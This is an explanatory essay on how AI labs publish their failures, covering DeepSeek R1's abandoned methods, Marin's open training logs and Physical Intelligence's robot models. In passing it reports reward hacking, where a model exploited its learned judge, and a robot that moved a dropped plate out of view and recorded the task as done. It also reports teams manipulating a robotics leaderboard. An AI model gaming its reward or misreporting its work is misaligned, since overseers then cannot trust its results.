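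But text offers far more possible continuations than a board game. A chess player usually has about 35 legal moves, so there are around 43,000 possible sequences of three moves. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has a quadrillion possible sequences of three tokens. DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each branch, but the model then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions that small changes couldn't improve.

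The value model was also hard to train. In the revised *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek explains that a model with a long chain of thought may later contradict what it wrote at the start, so a partial solution is a poor predictor of the final answer. Without a good value model, DeepSeek could not reproduce the cycle of improvement that made AlphaGo strong. It found that search, like process reward models, could still help a trained model answer questions.

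### Dead ends or failed attempts

DeepSeek treated both approaches as failed attempts, but wrote that its experience did not mean they couldn't produce good reasoning models. It gave no model sizes, settings, budgets or scores for them, so a reader can't tell whether it spent a week or several months on tree search.

Moonshot also built Kimi k1.5 without tree search, value models or process reward models. This makes DeepSeek's account more believable, but it shows only that a lab could match o1 without these techniques. Moonshot may have preferred a simpler system without testing the alternatives thoroughly.

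OpenAI's o1 results are better evidence that learned judges can be useful. OpenAI reported that o1's AIME score rose from 74% to 93% when a learned scoring function chose the best of 1,000 answers to each problem. It did not say whether the function scored individual steps or whole answers. Either way, the result supports DeepSeek's remark that such judges are useful for choosing among finished answers, even if they are hard to use in training.

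DeepSeek later returned to judging the reasoning itself. It had left mathematical proofs out of R1's training because it was hard to tell whether they were correct. In November 2025 it released DeepSeekMath-V2, which learned to write proofs using rewards from a second model trained to find mistakes in them. This differed somewhat from the approach DeepSeek had dropped, because the second model judged whole proofs instead of scoring every step.

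Value models also look better than they did in January 2025. The revised R1 paper compares DeepSeek's algorithm with PPO, an older one that relies on a value model. PPO did considerably worse on a mathematics test with a common default setting of 0.95, but nearly as well when DeepSeek changed the setting to 1. The experiment used a much smaller model than R1 and no tree search, but it shows that a lab that had tried only the default could have wrongly blamed the method for a poor choice of setting. Others kept working on related methods, and in May 2025 *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* introduced a new value-based way to train models to reason.

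The case for tree search is weaker. In a 2024 paper that DeepSeek cites, Feng and colleagues argued that a search like AlphaZero's could guide both a model's training and its answers. DeepSeek found that search could help with answers but not with training at a large scale. It remains unclear whether tree search is unworkable for training models on ordinary text or whether DeepSeek lacked a good enough value model.

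### Saving effort and discouraging others

DeepSeek's warning probably saved some labs money, but it is hard to say how much, because the same paper also described a method that worked, which gave labs less reason to try the alternatives. The warning mattered most to researchers who wanted to improve on R1, since scoring each step is an obvious thing to try next.

Suppose ten labs each planned to spend $300,000 on process reward models and all cancelled after reading the paper. If the idea can't work, they saved $3 million. If one of them would have made it work by building a better judge, they also lost an advance that could be worth far more, and nobody would know. In Akcigit and Liu's model, firms sometimes abandon a good line of research because they hear nothing from a rival. A published failure could have the same effect, particularly in a paper as famous as this one.

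DeepSeek reduced this risk by giving its reasons. A researcher who knows that the model exploited the judge, and not just that the approach failed, can try to build a judge that is harder to exploit. The later work on judges and value models also suggests that many researchers continued despite the reported failures, like most of the drug companies in Krieger's study. The two failures were still useful in October 2026, when *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) included them in a case study of how research projects develop.

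### Who used DeepSeek's work

Other groups quickly built on the successful part. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) cites Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open-source project that, like R1-Zero, applies reinforcement learning directly to a base model. *RLVE* (2025) cites DeepScaleR, a model with only 1.5 billion parameters whose developers reported that it beat o1-preview, the early version of o1. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, said in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) that almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning for language models might have been inspired by R1 in some way.

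R1 also shows its reasoning, which researchers could study along with its answers. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) tested how well models explore by having them combine elements to discover new ones. The researchers chose R1 partly because they could see how it reasoned. It came close to human performance but did worse than o1.

DeepSeek benefited too. By September 2025, R1 had 10.9 million downloads on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, more than any other open-weight model there. But R1 was also free, strong and reportedly cheap to train, and its release caused a sharp fall in US share prices that made headlines worldwide. DeepSeek would have become famous even without the paper, though it would have had much less influence on other labs' research.

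### Copying a model through its outputs

A lab can also copy some of a model's abilities without knowing how its developer trained it. In distillation, one model writes answers and another learns to imitate them. DeepSeek used R1's 800,000 training examples, most of them solutions written by an earlier version of the model, to train six smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. It also ran an experiment on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters to compare distillation with its own method:

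| Training of the 32-billion-parameter model | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps | 47.0% |
| Distillation | 72.6% |

For a lab with a small model, imitating a stronger model's reasoning was therefore cheaper and much more effective than repeating the published method. This helps to explain why OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought. If customers had been able to read it, rivals could have collected it and trained on it. DeepSeek released R1 with its reasoning visible and under a licence with few restrictions, so other labs could train on that reasoning as well as repeat the method.

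In January 2025, media reports suggested that researchers at OpenAI thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told Nature's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models. It acknowledged that the web pages used to train its base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have learned from them indirectly. It said it had not included those answers on purpose.

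Sun found this as convincing as anything in a scientific paper could be. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who reviewed the paper, couldn't be completely sure, but thought other labs' replications showed that the method worked well enough without OpenAI's outputs. The replications are good evidence that DeepSeek could have built R1 without copying, though they don't show that it did. DeepSeek also couldn't have obtained o1's raw reasoning simply by using the product, because OpenAI hid it. But DeepSeek has not released its training data, so outsiders can't settle the matter.

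The dispute also affects the four-month estimate. If R1's base model learned a significant amount from OpenAI's outputs, DeepSeek caught up so fast partly because OpenAI had been selling access to its models. No rule about publishing papers would have changed that.

### Peer review and what DeepSeek left out

Nature published the revised paper on 17 September 2025. Scientific American reported that R1 was thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review. In response to the referees, DeepSeek described the model in less human terms and added details about its data and safety. The revision also describes another failure. When DeepSeek used a reward model to make R1 more helpful, the reward scores kept rising while R1 got worse at programming. DeepSeek therefore used this reward only for the last 400 steps of the final training round.

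The revised paper gave the cost of training for the first time:

| Stage | GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The price per hour is an assumed rental rate for the chips. The total leaves out salaries, preliminary experiments on a smaller model, and the base model, which cost about $6 million. It also has no entry for the failed attempts at process reward models and tree search. A rival could roughly estimate the cost of repeating DeepSeek's success, but not how much money the warning about those failures might save.

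DeepSeek still withheld a lot of information. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, an AI governance researcher's account of a published critique, faults DeepSeek for not explaining where its data came from, how it collected them, or whether they raised copyright problems. DeepSeek's paper names some sources, such as two programming-contest websites, but gives little detail about the enormous collection of web pages and e-books behind the base model. These omissions are consistent with DeepSeek's low score on the 2025 transparency index.

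### The two labs since then

OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, seven months after R1. The timing suggests that competition from DeepSeek and other Chinese labs played a part, though OpenAI may have had other reasons. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture given that October, Lambert (2026) lists gpt-oss among the permissively licensed models and distinguishes such releases from fully open ones, like Marin's.

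In late 2026, OpenAI is still among the companies with the strongest models, so losing its lead in reasoning after about four months did it no lasting harm. Its money, staff and customers probably mattered more to its position than keeping one method secret.

DeepSeek is less prominent among open labs than it was. Lambert's timeline of key open-weight models includes none from DeepSeek for 2026. Of its four entries for that year, three are from the Chinese company Zhipu and one is from Moonshot. The timeline is one researcher's selection, so DeepSeek may have released models that it omits. DeepSeek's rivals may have overtaken it partly by using what it published, but they also had their own researchers and ideas, and Moonshot had matched o1 without DeepSeek's paper.

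Moonshot has since become more protective of its work. Lambert notes that the licence for its Kimi K3 model, released in July 2026, requires companies that sell access to the model to make a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million. DeepSeek's licence has no such condition.

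## Marin: training language models in public, failures included

Marin publishes its experiments while they are still running, whether or not they work, whereas DeepSeek described its two failed approaches only after it had finished R1. David Hall and Percy Liang started Marin at Stanford University in 2024. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), all of Marin's full-time engineers now work for Open Athena, a non-profit that tries to give academics access to the most advanced AI.

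### A public record of every experiment

At Marin, which calls itself an open lab, a typical experiment has four steps:

1. A researcher opens an "issue" on GitHub, a website for sharing code. This is a public page that describes the experiment, and anyone can comment on it.
2. The researcher runs the experiment from Marin's public code, which records the data and settings.
3. Measurements appear online while the model trains.
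4. The researcher adds a conclusion, even if the idea did not work.

One experiment in Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* compared many passes through high-quality text with a few passes through worse text, and the researcher's one-line conclusion was "There's no data like more data." Another entry reports that a new filter for choosing text seems to help, but that the question is still a loose end. Few journals would publish either result, but both show other labs what Marin has already tried.

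Meta set a precedent in 2022 by releasing a logbook of the problems its engineers faced while training OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters. The logbook accompanied the model's paper, *OPT* (2022). Hardware failures forced the engineers to restart training by hand at least 35 times in two months, and they replaced more than 100 machines. They also had to change settings during the run when training became unstable. Three years later, another lab's *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) cited the logbook as a rare example of thorough reporting.

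Outsiders who follow a Marin run can point out a problem in time for the team to fix it, whereas Meta's logbook could help only with later models. Earlier projects, including BLOOM and OLMo, also released logs and partly trained models, according to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). Marin differs mainly in making openness its normal way of working.

### Loss spikes in the 32B model

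In June 2025, Marin began training a 32-billion-parameter model, four times the size of its first. Most of the students had left for the summer. According to Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), one researcher, who was mostly working on other projects, kept the run going on chips that Google had donated.

Engineers monitor a training run through its loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). The loss should fall fairly smoothly, but Marin's kept spiking and then recovering. Outsiders who saw the spikes disagreed about how serious they were, and some told the team that the run was doomed. The spikes persisted from around step 70,000, and by step 80,000 the team could no longer control them.

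Marin lists everything it tried in its retrospective on the run. In the table, "gradient" means the adjustment that training calculates for the model's parameters at each step, and "optimizer" means the rule for applying it.

| Step | Attempted fix | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 56,400 | A tighter limit on the size of gradients, 0.2 instead of 1.0 | Spikes continued |
| 72,200 | A limit on updates much larger than recent ones | Spikes continued, perhaps less severely |
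| Before 80,000 | Skipping unusually large updates altogether | Spikes continued |
| 80,000 | Rebuilding the optimizer's record of past updates | Stable for a few thousand steps, then more spikes |
| 80,000 | A different optimizer, Muon | The loss eventually began to rise |
| 80,000 | A change of architecture, QK-Norm | Spikes disappeared |

QK-Norm rescales the queries and keys to a standard size before the model multiplies them to get attention scores, which it uses to compare words. Without this step, the queries and keys can grow so large that the scores become extreme. For example, if two words have scores of 2 and 1, softmax gives them weights of 73% and 27%. If the queries and keys both double in size, the scores become 8 and 4, and the weights become 98% and 2%. The model then attends almost entirely to one word, which can make training unstable.

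Marin added QK-Norm to the half-trained model instead of starting again. The loss rose once, recovered within about 10 billion tokens, or 300 steps, and did not spike again.

The team had known about QK-Norm from the start. Researchers at Google DeepMind and on the OLMo project had already reported that it helped to prevent spikes in large models. But Marin's smaller model had been stable without it, and so had a trial run of a larger one. In a report on the spikes, Marin admits that the team had been "too proud, too foolish to try" what everyone else had learned. Most drug companies also carried on after a rival's similar drug failed, and Marin's case suggests that one reason is that a warning from another lab is easy to discount when your own tests look fine.

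It may be possible to train a large model without QK-Norm, even though Marin's attempt failed. Marin points out that the developers of Meta's Llama 3 seem to have trained much larger models without it, perhaps because they chose better settings.

### Contaminated data and a faulty shuffle

Near the end of training, labs usually make smaller and smaller adjustments to the model and give it better data. Marin's first attempt at this final phase ran for 32,000 steps, and two mistakes spoiled it.

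The first mistake showed up on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, where the model scored about 22 points below the weakest model in the comparison. The team found that some of the test's questions had got into the training data, which Marin describes as cheating by accident. The team had changed its software to remove them, but the cluster still held an old copy of the file. Training on test questions would normally raise a model's score, but these were in a different format from the standard test, and the model did worse on the standard format because it was unfamiliar.

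The second mistake was in how the software shuffled the data. To avoid storing a long list, it calculated the position of each item with a formula:

p(x) = (ax + b) mod N

Here *N* is the number of items, *x* is an item's position in the new order, and "mod *N*" means the remainder after dividing by *N*. If *a* and *N* have no common factor, every item appears exactly once. With *N* = 10, *a* = 3 and *b* = 0, the order is 0, 3, 6, 9, 2, 5, 8, 1, 4, 7. But if *a* is 1, the items stay in their original order, and if *a* is small compared with *N*, the model still trains on long runs of similar documents.

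Near step 190,000, the loss on the training data suddenly shifted to a new level, but the loss on separate test text did not change. This suggested the model was fine and the data had changed. Marin replaced its shuffling formula with a Feistel shuffle, which splits each item's number into two halves and scrambles them several times.

The team went back to step 160,000 and repeated the whole phase. The discarded attempt had used about 1.07 trillion tokens, equal to a sixth of the final model's training. The second attempt raised the GSM8K score from 54.7 to 69.1 and the score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 29.3 to 42.7. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the better shuffle, because the team also changed the mathematics data and added Python code partway through.

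Marin's retrospective compares the finished model with others of similar size:

| Model | Average of 19 tests | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marin 32B | 65.2 | 69.1 | 15.3 | 42.7 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 63.2 | 76.4 | 12.7 | 23.8 |
| Google's Gemma 3 27B | 65.1 | 82.0 | 25.8 | 17.6 |
| Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B | 68.1 | 89.3 | 36.3 | 48.8 |

OLMo 2, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), had been the best model with fully open data and code. On a wider set of 42 tests, Marin 32B beat OLMo 2 on 32 of them and Gemma on 24. Olmo 3, which came out a month later, did about as well as Marin 32B overall and clearly better at mathematics and programming. Marin ran these tests itself, in English only, and Gemma can also handle images, but the result is still good for a training run that went wrong so often.

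### What another lab could reuse

A lab planning a similar model could add QK-Norm from the start, test its data shuffling, and search its training data, including old copies, for exam questions. It could take the code for all three from Marin.

The detailed record also lets other engineers question Marin's diagnosis. The team accidentally switched off its limit on large updates between about steps 74,000 and 80,000, just before the worst spikes. It acknowledges that this may have contributed to them. A short paper might well have omitted this, as DeepSeek's paper omitted the settings of its failed experiments. But another lab would need a skilled engineer to read the logs and work out which details mattered.

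Marin also gained from the attention. In its retrospective, Marin thanks several outsiders for advice on the spikes, including Alec Radford, who led OpenAI's early work on GPT. Another, Luca Soldaini, suggested skipping large updates, but that did not fix the problem.

Marin also relies heavily on other labs' openness. Held (2026), in *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*, explains that the data for Marin's latest large run came from 152 open datasets, but a handful of open-source labs supplied most of the text. The team has learned from the GSM8K mistake, and Marin's software now deletes any document that shares a run of 13 words with a test answer.

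### Predicting the loss in advance

Before a large run, Marin publishes the loss it expects, which it calls preregistering a forecast. It trains a series of much smaller models, fits a curve to their losses and extends the curve to the full-sized model. Such curves usually look something like this:

L = E + A / C^α

*L* is the loss and *C* is the amount of computation. The small runs determine the other three numbers, including *E*, the part of the loss that no amount of computation would remove.

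Marin's *About Delphi* describes a forecast for a 25-billion-parameter model that was accurate to within 0.2% despite using 300 times less computation than the model itself. Marin then tried a different kind of model, a mixture of experts, which contains many small networks called experts and saves computation by using only a few of them for each token. This one had 129 billion parameters and used 16 billion at a time.

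*Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives a predicted loss of 2.252. At that loss, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 10.5%. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that the final loss was within 1% of the prediction, or between about 2.23 and 2.27.

If doubling the computation lowers the loss by 3%, a model that ends 1% above its target loss has in effect wasted about a fifth of its computation. Without a published forecast, outsiders wouldn't notice, and the lab could announce the final loss or a few good test scores and call the run a success. OpenAI also reported accurate predictions for GPT-4, but it published them only after training the model, so readers couldn't tell whether other predictions had failed.

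Marin's largest model has 535 billion parameters and uses 23 billion at a time. It finished pretraining, the main stage of training, on 5 November 2026, after 18 trillion tokens. Marin had used runs 300 times smaller to predict the model's score on Paloma, a standard benchmark that measures how well a model predicts many kinds of text. It had posted the prediction in the run's GitHub issue so that anyone could check the result against it. In early September, when the run was only a couple of weeks old, Hall wrote that it was matching the forecasts and going "almost boringly well".

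The small test runs also exposed problems early. According to Huxiu, Marin trained four sizes of model, from 1.6 billion to 27.7 billion parameters, using about 1% of the final run's computation, and fixed an instability before launch. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) describes another problem, in the part of the model that converts tokens into numbers. The largest gradient spike was about 6 times the median gradient at the original learning rate (the size of the adjustments), but about 60 times the median when the team raised that rate by 20%. Another lab could use this warning without repeating the experiment.

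Marin still made changes during the 535B run. It updated the data mixture and later trained the model on longer passages. It also changed how its software sent tokens to the experts. Wojdyla (2026), in *Expert parallelism at hero scale*, explains that the original method gave each expert a fixed capacity and so dropped 3.4% of token-to-expert assignments. Marin presumably switched methods to drop fewer of them.

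These changes make the forecast a weaker test. Open Athena had announced that the team would keep improving the model during the run, and that the prediction was therefore a minimum. If the model beats the forecast, outsiders can't easily tell whether the forecast was accurate or the improvements made up for an error. Only a result worse than the forecast would be a clear failure.

A lab that publishes forecasts may also avoid unusual ideas because it wants its predictions to come true. Dial, who led the model's design, writes that one goal was to show that Marin could train large models predictably. A design very different from the earlier ones would have made the forecast less reliable, so it needed a bigger expected benefit to be worth trying. This caution was sensible because Marin was using borrowed chips and had a December deadline.

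### Behind the leaders, and short of data

In October 2026 Marin released Snowball, a model with 67 billion parameters that uses 2 billion at a time. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) estimates that Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. Snowball's average rank in Marin's tests was slightly better than that of OpenAI's gpt-oss, but the difference was well within the margin of error.

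Part of the gap comes from the later stages of training, where a lab teaches a model to follow instructions and solve problems. Feuer writes that very little good public data exists for reinforcement learning. Other new labs buy private datasets or hire large engineering teams, but Marin chose to build everything in the open. It published a map of more than 100 versions of Snowball, only 14 of which led to the released model. Most versions got worse on at least some tests, so other researchers can see many unsuccessful combinations as well as the one Marin kept.

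Snowball was also the first Marin model to receive substantial contributions from researchers outside Stanford and Open Athena. They came from Berkeley and the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany, and one developed a training method that made Snowball better at using a computer terminal. This help was free, but it took about two years to arrive.

Openness may also help Marin's parent organisation recruit. In *Meet Our Team*, Bushwick (2026) interviewed Gonzalo Benegas, who left academia for Open Athena and now trains models on DNA. Benegas liked being able to share results from the first day, without waiting for peer review, but he also wanted more computing power and a larger team than a university could offer. The interview is weak evidence, because an employer's blog is unlikely to feature staff who dislike its policies.

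### Who pays for Marin

Marin has no product to protect, and donors cover its costs. Google provided the chips for the earlier models, and the foundation of NVIDIA's Jensen Huang and his wife Lori donated the computing for the 535B run. Dial planned about 80 days of training on 768 NVIDIA chips. At the $2 an hour per chip that DeepSeek assumed for its older chips, that would cost about $3 million, and the newer chips are more expensive. Hall writes that Marin had reached the limit of what one employee could do with borrowed equipment. With Open Athena's support, it has grown from one full-time employee to ten.

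Some of these donors have commercial reasons to support open models. *Stanford's Marin foundation model* (Kilaru and Hall, 2025), a post on Google's developer blog, presents Marin as an example of what people can build with Google's chips and software. NVIDIA sells more chips if more organisations train models. In Bostrom's terms, the chips are a complementary asset, but the donors own them, not the lab that gives its work away. Liang has a related interest because he co-founded Together AI, which sells services for training and running open models.

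Marin shows that a small lab can publish its mistakes as it makes them and still train good models. A company that has to earn money from its models would risk much more by doing the same.

### The future of OLMo

Ai2's OLMo project is older and better funded than Marin. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the release of every stage of the model's development, with tools to trace its behaviour back to the training data. But in 2026 the project lost some of its leaders and faced doubts about its funding.

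Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, stepped down in March. Bill Hilf, who chairs Ai2's board, told the news site GeekWire that research on open models at the largest scale was extraordinarily expensive, and that the board had to consider whether it was the best use of charitable money. Later that month, Microsoft hired Farhadi and Hanna Hajishirzi, one of OLMo's leaders. People familiar with the situation told GeekWire that Ai2's main funder was replacing its general annual support with grants for specific proposals, and would probably favour practical uses of AI over building open models. A spokesperson replied that the funder was still developing its strategy.

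Ai2 is still developing OLMo. On 9 October 2026, it announced that the next model, which has a mixture-of-experts design, was in pretraining. On 30 November, it released Olmicro, five small models with their code, logs and partly trained versions, and said its commitment to accessible research had not changed. Ai2 is also part of a five-year, $152 million programme to build open models for science, funded by the US National Science Foundation and NVIDIA.

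The funder's reported preference does not seem to be a reaction against openness. Bishop (2026), in *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*, reports that Google gave Ai2 about $5 million and $1.8 million in computing credits to turn a weather model into a climate tool, and Ai2 will release the training code for that too. But large language models are expensive, and a lab that gives everything away can't use sales of one model to pay for the next. OLMo has survived so far, but it still depends on a few donors considering such models worth the money.

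### Whether companies have used Marin's findings

There is no public evidence that a commercial lab has changed its plans because of a Marin experiment. In the closest example, Google used its own software and chips to repeat the training of Ai2's 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. Ai2 cites this as proof that its fully open approach makes research reproducible. But Google had a product to promote, and the training run it repeated was a successful one.

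Companies may still be learning from Marin. Anyone can read its logs without asking, and a lab that adds QK-Norm or replaces a bad shuffle has no reason to say where it got the idea. The lab could also have learned about both from OLMo's researchers, who reported on them before Marin did.

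## Physical Intelligence: publishing robot models while rivals stay closed

Marin has nothing to sell, so it loses little by publishing its mistakes. Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company that makes AI models for other companies' robots, is supposed to become a business, but it has published its methods in detail since it started in 2024 and let anyone download its first models. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026) lists four of its founders: Karol Hausman, a former Google DeepMind researcher who now runs the company; the robotics professors Chelsea Finn of Stanford and Sergey Levine of Berkeley; and Lachy Groom, a former executive at the payments company Stripe.

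### How the models work

Physical Intelligence makes vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, Lee (2026) dates the breakthrough to July 2023, when Google took a language model that could also read images and trained it to produce robot actions directly.

Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe the company's April 2026 model, which works in four steps:

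1. Up to four cameras record the scene, and sensors report the positions of the robot's joints.
2. A network with 4 billion parameters interprets the pictures and the instruction. Physical Intelligence built it from Gemma 3, a model whose weights Google had released.
3. A smaller network plans the next 50 movements.
4. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 of them, and then the model looks again and makes a new plan.

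Most of the company's robots make 50 movements a second, so the model replans every third of a second or every half second. A separate model can generate an image of how the scene should look a few seconds later, as a goal for the robot.

### What the company released and what it kept

| Model | Announced | Description | Weights and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | October 2024 | Paper | Released in February 2025 |
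| π0-FAST | Early 2025 | Paper | Released in February 2025 |
| π0.5 | April 2025 | Paper | Released, but the code covers only part of the method |
| π0.6 and π\*0.6 (a version that learns from practice) | 2025 | Model card and paper | Not released |
| π0.7 | April 2026 | Paper | Not released |
| Models in the paid-for style of hosted service known as an API | October 2026 | Launch post | Access only through the company's servers |

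According to Hernández Dalas (2025), in *Physical Intelligence open-sources Pi0 robotics foundation model*, the February 2025 release included versions of π0 for two common research robots, along with code for running the model and adapting it to other robots. The company's online repository, *openpi*, which holds these files, describes base models trained on more than 10,000 hours of robot data. Physical Intelligence did not release those recordings, which are probably the hardest part for a rival to replace.

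Physical Intelligence has also published several techniques separately, including a way to train models five times faster and a memory system for tasks longer than ten minutes. A rival can use these in its own models without using π0.

### Success rates in the π0.7 paper

Ai and colleagues report that π0.7's success rate is often above 90% on tasks in its training data, but only 60–80% on unfamiliar tasks or familiar tasks with an unfamiliar robot.

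One experiment tested whether π0.7 could fold a T-shirt with two large industrial arms. The company had collected all its folding data on other robots, mostly much smaller and lighter ones. For comparison, ten of its most experienced operators tried the same task by remote control. They had never folded a shirt with those arms either, and each had three attempts without practice.

An attempt earned one point for each of three folds and up to three more for neatness. Only attempts that earned all six points counted as successes.

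| | π0.7 | Human operators |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 80% | 80.6% |
| Average score, as a share of six points | 85.6% | 90.9% |
| Average score in failed attempts | 28% | 53% |

The paper gives the first two rows, and the third follows from them. If 80% of π0.7's attempts scored 100%, they contributed 80 points to its average of 85.6. The other 20% contributed 5.6 points, so they averaged 28%, or less than two points out of six. The expert operators' failures averaged more than three points. π0.7 therefore succeeded about as often as the operators but did much worse when it failed, which would matter to a laundry that has to pay someone to fix the results.

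Thirty human attempts is a small sample. If 24 of them succeeded, the operators' true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 90%. The reported 80.6% also doesn't match a total of 30 attempts, because 24 successes would be 80% and 25 would be 83.3%. Perhaps the team counted an extra attempt.

### Learning from failed attempts

The paper also includes ablations, tests that remove one part of a method to see whether it matters. The ones most useful to a rival are about the model's training on failures. Many labs discard recordings of clumsy or unsuccessful attempts, because a robot that imitates them will be clumsy too. Physical Intelligence kept them, but labelled each recording with its speed, its quality from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot is performing a task, the company prompts the model for quality 5 and no mistakes.

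To test the labels, Ai and colleagues trained eight models on laundry recordings. They used the best 30%, 50% or 80% of the data, or all of it, each with and without labels. With labels, the model kept improving as they added worse recordings, but without labels the extra data could make it worse.

A lab that reads about this finding could start using recordings it would otherwise have deleted. It would need its own recordings, so the finding most helps labs that already have many robots. It also gives every lab a reason to keep recordings of its failures private, since they are now training data.

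The paper describes some other limits. Telling the robot to cook a sweet potato doesn't work unless a person first talks it through the steps. The training data are so varied that the company can't be sure which tasks are new to the model. In earlier models, a different way of controlling the arms brought no clear benefit. But the paper includes little about ideas the company tried and abandoned. A rival could learn more about dead ends from DeepSeek's short passage on two failed approaches.

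### Launch videos

Robots with very different success rates can all produce a good video. A robot that succeeds 70% of the time has a 91% chance of producing at least one good clip in two attempts. Levine makes a similar point in The Peterman Post's interview *Sergey Levine*. He says that the hard part of robotics is coping with new objects and places, and that only many trials can show whether a robot does this.

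He also describes some failures. One robot that was putting away kitchen utensils couldn't open the drawer and started putting them in the oven. Another dropped a plate on the floor, moved so that the plate was out of view, and recorded it as clean. A competitor couldn't learn from these stories how often such failures happen.

According to eWeek's *The Robot Olympics Put Household Chores to the Test*, Physical Intelligence said that the robots in its December 2025 videos of difficult chores worked without human control. That would rule out hidden remote control, but the company could still have shown only its best attempts.

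Longer recordings are better evidence. Physical Intelligence (2026) published a continuous video of a robot packing orders for a full shift at a warehouse customer of Ultra, a Physical Intelligence partner. The robot worked with 96.4% autonomy. If that is a share of time, people controlled it for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Ultra wrote that part of the post and has its own robots to sell, but viewers can at least see the robot's bad moments.

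### What outsiders found with the open models

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania ran more than 300 trials of a version of π0-FAST on a single robot arm in a kitchen. They improvised tasks and tried to break the model, as people do with a new chatbot. GRASP Lab's *Evaluating π0 in the Wild* is enthusiastic about the model but puts its success rate at only 20–50% on simple tasks, without any adjustment to the new setting. Some of its problems were very specific:

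- The robot never managed to "close the toilet" on a toy toilet, but always succeeded when the researchers asked it to "close the white lid of the toilet".
- It succeeded in all four trials with both cameras clear, and in none of four with the camera on its wrist covered.
- It sometimes took hold of a drawer handle and froze.
- It had no safety constraints and sometimes hit or gripped a person's hand.

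The researchers think the robot froze because the model chooses the most likely next action, and in its training recordings a hand on a handle mostly stays still. Physical Intelligence's staff suggested adding some randomness so that the robot would occasionally try pulling. The explanation is plausible, but the trials were informal, and the researchers don't present them as a full evaluation.

Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, designed a more systematic comparison. A central server picks two models at random for an evaluator at one of seven universities, who then sets up any task on a standard robot arm. The evaluator runs both models without knowing which is which, scores their progress from 0 to 100 and chooses a winner. To turn these choices into a ranking, researchers can use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor an ability θ:

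chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θA − θB)))

If A's ability is higher by 1, A should win 73% of the time. Atreya and colleagues extended the formula to allow for tasks that are too easy or too hard to separate two models.

They collected 612 comparisons. To check the ranking, evaluators also ran the other five models on every task, for a total of 4,284 trials. The strongest model was the version of π0-FAST that the Pennsylvania group had tested. But all seven models were built on either π0 or PaliGemma, an open Google model, so the trials don't show how well Figure's or Tesla's robots perform. Finn, Levine and Karl Pertsch, who all work on Physical Intelligence's models, were also among the authors. The blind design makes biased scoring less likely, but they helped choose the robot and the rules.

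RoboArena is robotics' closest equivalent to the tables of engine performance that Cornish mines published. A team gets one comparison of its own model for each one it runs for others. Unlike the mines' figures, the results cover only one kind of robot arm.

The exchange also gave teams a reason to cheat. In June 2026, Pertsch announced in *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena* that the organisers had found evidence of manipulation and changed their procedures. According to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, some teams had volunteered as evaluators but often didn't finish their assigned comparisons.

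Models in RoboArena run on their owners' servers, so closed labs could enter the same blind tests without releasing their weights. Downloadable weights matter more to people who want to change a model. In December 2026, AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI* reported that Multiverse Computing had shrunk π0.5 by 60% to run on a small, cheap computer. Multiverse said the smaller version also scored higher on three benchmarks.

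### Who gained from the tests

Outside researchers ran thousands of trials of Physical Intelligence's models, in rooms the company's engineers had never seen. The Pennsylvania group pointed out that π0 had no memory from one moment to the next, and in March 2026 the company published its memory system. Its engineers surely knew about the limitation already, so they may have learned from the tests only how much it mattered in practice.

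Rivals could read the same results for free, and they also got a fixed model to try to outperform. *Flex-π* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) advertises a model that runs faster than π0.5. A benchmark from NVIDIA ranks π0-FAST 18th, with 98 successes in 420 attempts, and the original π0 20th, with 27. Those two were among the company's oldest models. People who compare robot models in public tend to use versions they can download, so they may judge an open lab by its old work for years. A salesperson at a closed company can quote π0's failures to a customer, and Physical Intelligence has no equivalent figures about the rival's model to quote in reply.

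University researchers probably gained the most. Before π0, the Pennsylvania group notes, they couldn't download someone else's controller and expect it to do even simple tasks on their own robot.

### The founders' reasons

When Physical Intelligence released π0, it said it wanted anyone to be able to adapt the model to their own robots and tasks. Levine gave broader reasons in his interview. He thinks robotics has been slow to share data, that nobody can build a truly general model from one industry's data alone, and that it will take more than one company to change how people think. He also sees healthy open source as one of the lessons from China's robotics industry.

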